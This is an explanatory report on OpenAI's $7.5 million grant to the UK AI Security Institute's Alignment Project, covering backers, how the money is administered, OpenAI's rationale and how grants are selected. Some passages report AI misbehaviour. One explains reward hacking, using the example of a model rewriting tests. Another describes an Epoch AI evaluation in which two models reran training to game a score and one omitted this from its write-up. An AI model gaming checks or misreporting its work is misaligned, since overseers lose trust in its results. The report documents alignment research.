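# OpenAI's $7.5 Million Grant to the Alignment Project

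## What did OpenAI commit, and who handles the money?

On 19 February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on AI alignment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, launched the fund in July 2025 and leads the group of governments, companies, philanthropies and investors that fund it. Several other new backers joined at the same time as OpenAI, and AISI also announced the fund's first 60 grants. Renaissance Philanthropy, a US nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's grant.

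Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend, without harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. Suppose a developer trains a model to repair faulty software and rewards it whenever the repaired program passes a set of automatic tests. Because the reward depends only on the tests, a model that rewrites them gets the same reward as one that fixes the fault, so training reinforces either behaviour. Researchers call this kind of exploit reward hacking. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that one of the fund's Canadian grantees, Linglong Kong of the University of Alberta, is studying whether further training can reliably correct such failures once a system is in use. The UK AI Security Institute's main argument for having a fund is that today's methods for training and controlling AI are "likely insufficient" for future systems.

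OpenAI, like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is one of a handful of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. A good deal of alignment research happens inside these companies because they have the models and computing power that many experiments require. The Alignment Project mainly funds independent research, which here means research done outside the frontier labs, whether or not it is free of its funders' influence.

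AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry in charge of British AI policy. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests AI models for dangerous abilities and studies safeguards, but it is not a regulator. It has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's home page. OpenAI and the British government had already signed a strategic agreement in July 2025 on AI security, infrastructure and the use of AI in public services, as Tech.eu reported in *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

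### The fund and its backers

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government offered grants of up to £1 million for researchers, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and venture capital for companies working on commercial alignment products in its launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Such credits are a common way to give researchers compute, the computing power needed to train or run AI models.

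Seven months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced another £12 million in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, bringing the total to £27 million. Six backers joined at that point, including OpenAI. The table lists all the backers by type.

| Type | Backers from July 2025 | Backers from February 2026 | Amounts made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and public research bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Australia's AI Safety Institute | Up to $1 million from Canada, through CIFAR |
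| Companies | AWS, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in credits from AWS |
| Philanthropies | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy | None |
| Venture investors | Safe AI Fund | Sympatico Ventures | None |

UK Research and Innovation is Britain's main public funder of research, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a smaller public body that funds riskier projects. Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the country's industry department, according to its *About us* page, much as AISI is part of DSIT. CIFAR is a charity, but it fits best with the public bodies because it gets much of its support from Canadian governments and distributes the Canadian AI Safety Institute's money to researchers. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work, describes the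 AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as an independent funder in the same field. The Safe AI Fund is run by a former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, according to the forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*.

Very few of the backers' individual contributions have been made public. National Technology News reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition* that Microsoft had pledged an undisclosed amount. The British government did not state the size of its own share in either announcement. Anthropic's contribution may be partly or wholly in kind, since Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* named Anthropic and AWS as sources of compute at the launch.

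*Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025), published when applications opened, reported that the Canadian AI Safety Institute had promised up to $1 million specifically for Canadian research. The following February, CIFAR named four projects, each with $165,000 for one year and a possible second year. That comes to $660,000 for the first year, or $1.32 million if all four projects continue. Brooks does not specify the currency, but it is presumably Canadian dollars, which would make the $1 million worth a little over half a million pounds.

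OpenAI's grant and the Canadian money together come to about £6 million. There is no public breakdown by backer for the rest, which is more than three-quarters of the fund. OpenAI made the largest disclosed cash contribution, but the British government or another backer may well have put in more.

### The announcement

OpenAI published its post on 19 February 2026. *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, is timestamped 18:03 GMT that day. CIFAR announced its four Canadian projects on the same date.

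The Deputy Prime Minister, David Lammy, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made the British government's announcement at the AI Impact Summit in India. The press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, is dated 19 February, but its text refers to "today (Friday 20 February)", the closing day of the summit. The department probably wrote the text for the following morning and put it online the evening before. Either date for the grant is therefore defensible, although OpenAI's own commitment dates from the 19th.

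OpenAI committed $7.5 million. The British release gave the contribution as £5.6 million, which OpenAI also said was the value of the dollar amount at the exchange rate of the time. Neither party has said who bears the difference if the rate changes before the money is paid.

### How much of the fund is OpenAI's?

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the £27 million fund and about 47% of the £12 million added in February. The remaining £6.4 million came from Microsoft, the Australian institute and the other new funders, possibly along with larger contributions from the original backers.

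If AISI spread £27 million evenly over 60 projects, each would receive £450,000, and OpenAI's £5.6 million would cover about 12 of them. The fund normally awards between £50,000 and £1 million per project, so the same £5.6 million could cover five of the largest grants or 112 of the smallest. The Canadian projects are near the bottom of that range, at roughly £90,000 each for the first year if the figures are in Canadian dollars.

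This calculation assumes that the whole £27 million went to the first 60 projects. That was uncertain in February, because the government described the money as "available" and promised a second round of applications for the summer, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) might have been holding some of it back. By August 2026, AISI had reported on the fund's home page that over £27 million went to over 60 projects in the first round. Both numbers are minimums, so £450,000 per project remains a reasonable estimate.

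It also assumes that the £27 million excludes the value of computing credits. The evidence from 2025 supports this fairly well. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a document for applicants, put the amount "available for distribution" to research proposals at £15 million and described a separate compute budget with AWS and other providers. Davidson listed the AWS credits as an addition to the fund. The official grant listing, the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, also lists funding and compute separately.

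There is less evidence about whether the larger total, £27 million, includes credits. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in February that the money supports "people, time, compute and collaboration". "Compute" might mean credits, but it could equally mean compute that researchers buy with their grants, which the fund's rules allow. Microsoft also sells cloud computing, and nobody has announced whether its pledge is cash or credits. The table shows how much the results would change if the £27 million included all £5 million of AWS credits.

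| | £27 million is all money | £27 million includes £5 million of credits |
|---|---|---|
| Money for projects | £27 million | £22 million |
| Average over 60 projects | £450,000 | about £367,000 |
| OpenAI's share of the money | about 21% | about 25% |
| Average grants equal to OpenAI's contribution | about 12 | about 15 |

The first column is more likely to be right, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners consistently kept the credits separate from the fund in 2025. Venture capital adds a smaller uncertainty. AISI told applicants that companies might receive investment in exchange for shares, while universities and nonprofits would receive grants. If the £27 million includes any such investments, part of it is not grant money, and the average grant would change again.

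The figure of 12 grants indicates only the size of OpenAI's contribution. OpenAI has not published a list of the projects its money supports. It said the contribution would fund more of the proposals that had already passed the fund's expert review, without changing how AISI chose them.

### Renaissance Philanthropy and the route of the money

OpenAI's post about the grant, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, describes how the grant is handled in a single sentence, which states that Renaissance Philanthropy "is supporting the grant's administration."

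Tom Kalil, who worked on science policy for Presidents Clinton and Obama, launched Renaissance Philanthropy in May 2024. He was previously chief innovation officer at Schmidt Futures, another philanthropic organisation. In its launch announcement, *Former Clinton and Obama Science Staffer Launches New Philanthropic Organization* (2024), Renaissance Philanthropy offered to help wealthy individuals, families and foundations design and run science and technology programmes. It argued that many such donors want to support new ideas but lack the time and expertise to find them.

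Renaissance Philanthropy usually sets up a fund with a fixed lifetime and a specific thesis about what a field needs, then lets an expert in that field direct the spending. Its *The Fund Model* compares this with venture capital, in which investors pool their money and a specialist firm chooses the companies. The organisation is a registered charity under US tax law, and its AI for Math Fund announced $18 million in grants in September 2025, according to Renaissance Philanthropy. In a press release in the National Law Review, *Renaissance Philanthropy mobilised $533M towards a new model for science and innovation*, it claims to have mobilised $533 million altogether.

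The Alignment Project does not follow this model. AISI had already designed the fund, recruited the advisers and assessed the applications before Renaissance joined, so Renaissance's role in OpenAI's grant is presumably closer to that of a paymaster or contract manager. Renaissance did have some experience working with the same ministry, as its *Programs* page describes a joint call with DSIT for proposals for new scientific datasets. The page does not list the Alignment Project.

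Renaissance is also on the fund's list of backers, which it joined in the same month as OpenAI. It may have contributed its own money, or AISI may have listed it because OpenAI's grant passes through it, but no announcement confirms either explanation. If the second is correct, the list counts one contribution under two names.

The phrase "supporting the grant's administration" could describe several arrangements. OpenAI might pay Renaissance, which then transfers the money to DSIT or pays universities itself, or Renaissance might handle paperwork while OpenAI pays the British government directly. AISI's rules allow more than one of these. Its document for applicants states that each grant comes with a funding agreement between "the funder(s)" and the researcher's institution, and it distinguishes projects that AISI funds directly from projects under the wider coalition. CIFAR, for example,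 supports its four Canadian projects through its own research programme. Although the Alignment Project is described as a £27 million fund, the money is not necessarily held in one place, and OpenAI's contribution could be held by AISI or separately.

OpenAI did not publish a payment schedule. It called the $7.5 million both a commitment and a grant, and the British government called it a pledge. These words could describe a single payment in February 2026 or instalments over the life of the projects. The difference matters because a donor that pays in instalments can delay or withhold later ones if the agreement allows it.

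OpenAI also did not say which legal entity is paying. "OpenAI" can mean the business that develops and sells AI models, or the whole group, which includes the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business and makes its own charitable grants. The announcement uses "we" throughout, including when it describes the company's internal research, which suggests, but does not confirm, that the business is paying. Which entity pays affects whether the $7.5 million counts as company spending on safety or as charitable giving by the Foundation.

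Neither OpenAI nor the British government published an agreement between OpenAI, Renaissance Philanthropy and AISI with the announcement. Such an agreement would normally set out when the money is due, what reports the donor receives and on what grounds the donor can end its support. It would also cover any rights over the research, such as early access to results.

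## Why did OpenAI say it was paying for research outside the company?

OpenAI justified the grant by describing a division of labour between frontier labs and outside researchers. Its announcement said that alignment research has to "keep pace and scale diversity" as AI systems become more capable and autonomous. In its view, labs are best placed to do the work that needs the newest models and large amounts of compute, but they have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. Today's dominant methods might also fail on more capable systems, particularly if a fundamental breakthrough changes how developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The field would then need "uncorrelated" research, which could succeed even if the labs' methods were wrong. Since nobody knows which approaches will last,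 OpenAI wanted more people to try different ones.

Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, gave a shorter explanation in the UK government's press release. She said that no organisation would solve the hardest problems alone, and called for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". She presented the grant as a complement to OpenAI's internal work. She did not mention comparative advantage or the possibility that current methods would stop working.

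The UK AI Security Institute gave some of these reasons before OpenAI did. In its 2025 call for applications, it said it wanted to "expand the scale and diversity of ideas" in alignment and to fund "mitigations to safety and security risks from misaligned systems". OpenAI used almost the same words to describe what its money would support. Such overlap is normal when a donor joins an existing programme, but it makes the announcement weaker evidence of how OpenAI weighed the question internally.

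The worry about pace looks better founded now than it did in February. In September, the company wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". It also said it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

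METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that this was not a controlled experiment, and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Grants to universities and small nonprofits can't do much about a speed-up of that size, so the case for OpenAI's grant depends mostly on diversity.

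### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is an idea from economics about who should do which job. The party with the comparative advantage is the one that gives up least by doing the job, even if another party is better at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a month a lab team can run four large experiments or prove two theorems, while a university team can run one experiment or prove one theorem. The lab is better at both, but it gives up two experiments for each theorem it proves. The university gives up only one, so it has the comparative advantage in theorems.

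In this strict sense OpenAI's claim is almost true by definition, because a lab with a comparative advantage in large experiments must lack one somewhere else. But the advantages can shift. Suppose the lab acquires an AI model that lets it prove 200 theorems a month. It now gives up only a fiftieth of an experiment for each theorem, and gains the comparative advantage in theory. If the university gets the same model and can prove 100 theorems a month, it gives up a hundredth of an experiment for each and keeps the advantage. The argument for outside theory therefore depends a good deal on which models outsiders can use, and how soon.

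### Can outsiders do good work without frontier models?

OpenAI bases its case for doing much of its alignment work internally partly on iterative deployment, which means gradually making a model more capable and more widely available, watching how it fails, and strengthening the safeguards along the way. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it learns from this process "rather than just theoretical principles".

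OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. Outside researchers could hardly have found these failures first because they did not have the model.

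Iterative deployment has critics. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's account of its approach biases it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Iterative deployment also works only for failures that show up early enough to correct. Resolution, an alignment nonprofit, similarly calls most lab approaches "essentially reactive" and says they work but give little insight into when they will fail. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, launched Resolution in 2026 with other members of the team that ran the Alignment Project and researchers from Timaeus, another alignment group.

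Some outside projects need no frontier model at all. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT have a grant to study incentives and rules for AI systems, which is largely mathematical work. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a more predictable way to train models, for which they need computing power but not necessarily the newest model. A researcher who wants to know how the most capable agents behave over several days of work does need those agents. ("Agents" here means AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own.)

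Access has been limited for that third kind of project. OpenAI's announcement mentioned optional compute and expert support for grantees, but no access to unreleased models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised "employee level" access to outside researchers who evaluate its models for safety, but Huo (2026) found that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If specialist evaluators get less access than they expected, an economist or mathematician with a grant is unlikely to get more than they do. OpenAI has also offered 100,000 academic researchers free use of its most advanced ChatGPT models, which can assist with their work but do not let them inspect or alter the training of a frontier model.

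Resolution predicts that the problem will get worse. Some of the strongest models will stay out of general use for long periods, it says, and labs may refuse to share them with organisations that have not invested heavily in security. Small university teams would find such security hard to afford. A lab might even be unable to share a model if someone else has a say in who gets access.

### Does theory still favour outsiders?

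Theory used to be the obvious research to leave to outsiders, because mathematicians need little equipment. OpenAI's announcement listed cryptography, information theory and computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require, among the fund's subjects. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published the day after the grant, contains an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems.

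By August, an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had produced new results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes problems in arithmetic circuit complexity, quantum complexity and lattice cryptography, which overlap with the subjects OpenAI had named in February. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in early September, and Anthropic and Google reported mathematical advances of their own, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). In October, OpenAI released more results from an internal model.

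Outsiders no longer have an edge in proving a theorem that somebody has already stated, because a lab can put its strongest unreleased model on the problem before anyone else has it. The judgment to decide which theorem would help with alignment is still scarce. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that current models have less of this sort of tacit knowledge than the best human researchers.

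OpenAI's own figures fit this fairly well. For *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), its November report, the company measured how its researchers use agents. The Rundown AI gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | Agents' success rate in March 2026 | Agents' success rate in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

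The mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about three-quarters of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Researchers complained about the agents' judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

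The research group Epoch AI tested whether models can invent something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised AI chips to devise a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

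Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Sol left this out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing. GPT-6 Astra, which appeared to have memorised the paper, scored higher but still did not match the original result. This was a single task in experimental machine learning, and Sol and Fable 5 were no longer the newest models by the time Epoch published. The test is better evidence that people still had to check AI research closely in October 2026 than that models can't contribute original ideas.

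Evidence from other fields is mixed. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" already exceeds that of human experts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, so any estimate of the remaining gap may soon be out of date.

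The most relevant test concerned alignment itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures, with a comparison group of 28 people who each had at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the failure in question. AI agents could reduce failures that people had already defined and could measure. According to the paper's discussion, this may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Resolution shares this concern and cites *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026), which argues that some of an AI's mistakes will be very hard to catch when a project relies on judgment.

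Outsiders therefore have a narrower advantage than OpenAI's announcement implied. Lab researchers have good judgment too, and they have better tools. But their time is in demand, and Resolution describes a strong pull inside labs towards urgent, near-term safety work. A professor with a grant can spend a year on a question that no lab would put ahead of its next model. That is a comparative advantage, but only if the professor can afford similar tools.

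In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, up from just over $600 in mid-August, according to The Rundown AI. These figures are based on the list prices outside customers would pay, not on what OpenAI spends. Over 230 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $552,000, or about £410,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used for the grant. The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000, so an outside team that gave one researcher the same support for a year would have about £40,000 left for salaries and other expenses, unless it had credits or free access.

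The people who ran the fund evidently no longer think theory is cheap. Resolution has since obtained a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, partly to buy this kind of computing power. It said the money would put rigorous alignment research on "(closer to) even footing" with the labs.

### How uncorrelated is the research?

OpenAI also argued that some research is worth having because it does not depend on the labs' approach. Suppose, for illustration, that five approaches to alignment each have a 20% chance of working. If they are independent, there is about a 67% chance that at least one works, because the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If they all rest on the same idea and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 20%, the same as for one approach.

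An intermediate case is probably more realistic. Suppose all five approaches share an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true. They all fail if it is false, but each has an independent 40% chance of working if it is true. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall.

| Relationship between the five approaches | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Independent | 67% |
| Share one assumption that may be false | 46% |
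| Succeed or fail together | 20% |

A less promising approach can therefore help more than a promising one if it is independent of the approaches already being tried. If five approaches have a 20% chance of working and succeed or fail together, adding a sixth of the same kind leaves the chance that at least one works at 20%. Adding an independent approach with a 10% chance of working raises it to 28%.

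The idea that the labs' own work is highly correlated has some support. Resolution believes safety teams inside the labs have converged on a few approaches, nearly all of which rely on experiments rather than theory. Its founders know the field well, and Irving previously worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But they were also raising money for an alternative, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem.

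The Alignment Project's grants are less clearly independent of that work. Bergemann and Morris's research could remain useful even if the labs' training methods failed, because an AI system would still need rules and incentives around it. Silverstein and Ganguli's method has an unusual starting point, but it will matter only if developers continue to train large neural networks. A third grantee, the nonprofit LawZero, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which differs considerably from the labs' efforts to build agents.

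Irving, whose team runs the fund, also worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, where he helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He has also worked on the theory of debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the result. His team is likely to recognise good work in both areas, although the fund also supported economists and physicists who have little to do with either.

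AI tools may make outside research more like the labs' over time. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that those exploring new research directions often asked it what to investigate. If hundreds of alignment researchers get suggestions from the same few models, their ideas could converge. The study did not test for convergence, so this is only a possibility. Funding for outside research is also partly correlated with the labs' fortunes. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that future philanthropic funding for AI safety depends heavily on AI companies' stock market listings.

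OpenAI did not say how it judged the overlap between the fund's projects and its own research. The middle row of the table probably describes the overlap best: the projects bring in different ideas, but many would lose much of their value if AI stopped being based on large neural networks.

### Why OpenAI chose AISI

OpenAI gave mostly practical reasons for using the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already had a coalition of governments, companies, philanthropies and academics, a grantmaking process under way, and a large pool of proposals that experts had reviewed. It had received more than 800 applications by the time OpenAI joined. AISI also had a public mandate to work on serious AI risks and experience running research programmes.

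These are good reasons if the aim is to get money to researchers quickly, but they have less to do with the argument about uncorrelated research. AISI had asked for proposals from a wide range of disciplines, but it assessed each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. A proposal can do well on all five and still share its main assumption with the labs. AISI's experience also became a weaker reason within months, when Irving and several of his colleagues moved to Resolution.

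### Other possible motives

Critics have accused OpenAI of using research grants to improve its reputation, most clearly over a separate programme that funds research on AI and mental health. In a December 2025 article in Tech Policy Press, scientists who study AI and developmental psychology called that funding "grantwashing", meaning small grants that make a company look responsible. The grants were worth $5,000 to $100,000 each, while the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024.

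That criticism applies less well here because the average Alignment Project grant is about $600,000, close to the American median, and AISI rather than OpenAI chose the recipients. OpenAI still gained favourable publicity from a government announcement at an international summit, and someone at the company had probably considered this. Why the company gave the money is a separate question from whether sponsorship affects what researchers study or publish.

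OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with the British government, including DSIT. Its 2025 agreement with the government already covered the use of AI in public services. Ministers presented the grant partly as a way to encourage people to use AI, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". OpenAI sells AI, so it would benefit if alignment research increased public trust in the technology.

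The evidence that OpenAI wanted goodwill from the government is circumstantial: the timing, the existing agreement and the interests the two share. Trade coverage such as Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* repeated the official statements and did not suggest another motive. Even if OpenAI did want goodwill, its stated reasons could still be true, since a company can want both better alignment research and a friendlier government.

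## How were the projects chosen, on what terms, and will there be another round?

AISI designed the selection process, and took in all the applications, months before OpenAI joined the fund. The first round had two stages: a short application open to any eligible researcher, and a full proposal from those who made the shortlist. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written in August 2025, gave this timetable:

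| Step | Planned date in 2025 | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for expressions of interest | 10 September | Applicants |
| Eligibility and quality review | By 17 September | AISI staff, including the Research Sponsors |
| Full proposals due | 15 October | Shortlisted applicants, each with a Research Sponsor |
| Funding decisions | 5 to 19 November | An assessment panel, then a selection board |

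### From 800 applications to 60 grants

In the expression of interest, applicants had 500 words for the research problem, 500 for the planned results and timetable, and 200 for the budget, and they listed five earlier pieces of relevant work. AISI then checked that each application came from a university, nonprofit or company, and looked for signs of fraud or financial trouble. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the organisation, so most PhD students could take part only as collaborators. AISI offered to pair independent researchers with an organisation that could receive the money for them.

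Research Sponsors judged the quality of the applications that passed these checks. A Research Sponsor is an AISI researcher who helps a shortlisted applicant improve a proposal and follows the project afterwards. The timetable allowed a week for this review, and AISI presumably did not expect more than 800 applications when it set that schedule. A team of 20 would have had to read about 40 each. The applications were short enough to make that possible, but reviewers would have had little time to work through an idea from an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

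Shortlisted applicants had up to four weeks with their Research Sponsor. According to the UK AI Security Institute's answers to applicants' questions, the sponsor could help narrow the research question, criticise the methods, point out risks and match the budget to the work. The sponsor also checked the final draft before the applicant submitted it.

AISI kept the sponsors off the assessment panel because someone who has spent a month improving a proposal may want it to win. AISI called this "advocacy bias". The panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions. The February 2026 announcement refers to "expert reviewers and a moderation board", which are probably the same two bodies.

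The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, the UK AI Security Institute reported. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Since the total was "800+", the success rates for the whole pool are upper limits:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 800 | | 100% |
| Shortlisted | 101 | Under 13% | Under 13% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% | Under 7.5% |

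Most applicants therefore failed at the first stage, where they were judged on about 1,200 words, and AISI had told them not to expect individual feedback. The sponsors had no vote on the final awards, but they had a large say in this earlier stage, which rejected a much larger share of applicants.

One award raises a question about conflicts of interest. LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, won a grant, and AISI lists Bengio among the expert advisers who "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. AISI had promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards, and there is no sign that Bengio judged any applications. But the announcement did not name the reviewers or the board members, so outsiders cannot easily check.

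### The five criteria

An application had to pass all five of AISI's criteria, so a brilliant idea could not make up for a weak plan.

- Relevance: the proposal addresses a well-defined problem and contributes to the fund's aims, preferably in one of its priority research areas.
- Feasibility: the objectives and methods are clear, and the team could realistically finish within the time and budget. Applicants also had to consider what might go wrong.
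- Innovation: the work goes beyond small improvements to existing research.
- Actionability: the project has tangible outputs and a route by which somebody could use them. AISI suggested considering the needs of industry and regulators.
- Capacity: the team has the expertise and track record to do the work, and has asked for a reasonable amount of money.

Bei Jiang's project at the University of Alberta, as Brooks describes it, is a fairly clear example of how a proposal could meet the selection criteria. Jiang wants to estimate how often language models fail in ways too rare for ordinary testing to catch. The project is feasible because the statistical tools already exist, and it is new because few people have applied them to language models. Developers and regulators could use the results to compare models or set safety standards.

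The rule is harder on speculative research. A mathematician with a strange idea about what "alignment" should mean might have trouble describing a tangible output, let alone one that fits the needs of industry. AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between quick results and distant ones. But when asked which criteria tended to decide the shortlist, it said the strongest candidates would show relevance, feasibility and practical impact, while also being novel and technically sound. Although OpenAI had praised "blue-sky ideas" in its announcement, this process probably favoured somewhat more practical ones.

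AISI was more flexible about applicants' backgrounds. It invited researchers who had never worked on alignment, and it seems to have meant this, since the grantees include economists and physicists. It was less encouraging to people new to research, saying that approval was "less likely" without evidence that they had delivered relevant work before.

### What the grantees agreed to

Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million, though the backers could agree to larger ones. The grants cover all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries, software, data, computing, travel and a share of office overheads. Researchers can't spend the money on lobbying, on general training or on equipment they will mostly use after the project ends.

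AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the fund in general, but it seems to have been flexible. Three researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, have a two-year grant from DSIT to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. The grant pays for five people to work on this full time.

The fund pays monthly in arrears, so an institution spends its own money first and claims it back after reporting on agreed milestones. For a grant of £450,000 over 18 months, that would be about £25,000 a month. A large university could easily cover that, but a nonprofit with two employees might not have the cash. AISI was willing to consider a single advance payment, but only in exceptional circumstances.

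Grantees must also report to AISI. They typically have a monthly call with their Research Sponsor and submit a final report, which AISI checks against what they promised. If a team can't finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

The grantees own what they produce, but they give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide and permanent licence to use it. The licence is non-exclusive, so the researchers can still sell or license the work to others. It is also sub-licensable, so the Alignment Project can pass its rights on. AISI did not say in its answers to applicants who might receive a sub-licence. The Alignment Project is a coalition, and a company that backs it could in principle receive one.

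AISI said it would decide any limits on publication case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project, so researchers have no general promise that they may publish whatever they find. It advised them to clarify the requirements with their funder before releasing results. It expected standard grant rules to apply to most projects, though commercially sensitive work funded by venture investors might face extra limits.

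Different rules apply to companies, which may receive investment instead of a grant. Only some of the fund's backers accepted applications from companies. Under British subsidy law, a business could also be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three financial years.

AISI wrote all these terms in August 2025, six months before OpenAI joined. It described the funding agreement as "typically not negotiable", so most grantees probably signed similar terms. A project supported by OpenAI's money could still have different terms, especially on publication, because AISI had explicitly allowed for each funder's expectations there.

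### How much research did OpenAI's money add?

The dates support OpenAI's statement that its money did not influence how AISI chose the projects. Applications closed five months before OpenAI announced its grant, and AISI had planned to make its decisions three months before the announcement. However, AISI's rules allowed each backer to review and score full applications by its own criteria. OpenAI could have asked to do this if it was already in talks with AISI while the panel was at work, though its statement implies that it didn't.

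OpenAI also said the money increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the fund could support in the current round. This is a claim about additionality, meaning how much research would not have happened without the grant. The original budget allows a rough test. The table shows how many projects different amounts would cover if the average grant had stayed at £450,000.

| Money available | Projects | Share of the 101 on the shortlist |
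|---|---|---|
| £15 million (the original budget) | 33 | 33% |
| £21.4 million (the final budget without OpenAI) | 48 | 48% |
| £27 million (the final budget) | 60 | 59% |

On these figures, the new backers together nearly doubled the size of the first round, and OpenAI accounted for about 12 of the 27 extra projects. This estimate is based only on budgets, and the true effect could be smaller for several reasons.

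Another funder might have filled the gap, since AISI was well placed to raise money, with a list of good proposals and a government summit at which to announce them. AISI could also have made each grant smaller and funded nearly as many projects with less money. In that case, OpenAI's contribution made some projects bigger, which is also useful but differs from the effect OpenAI claimed.

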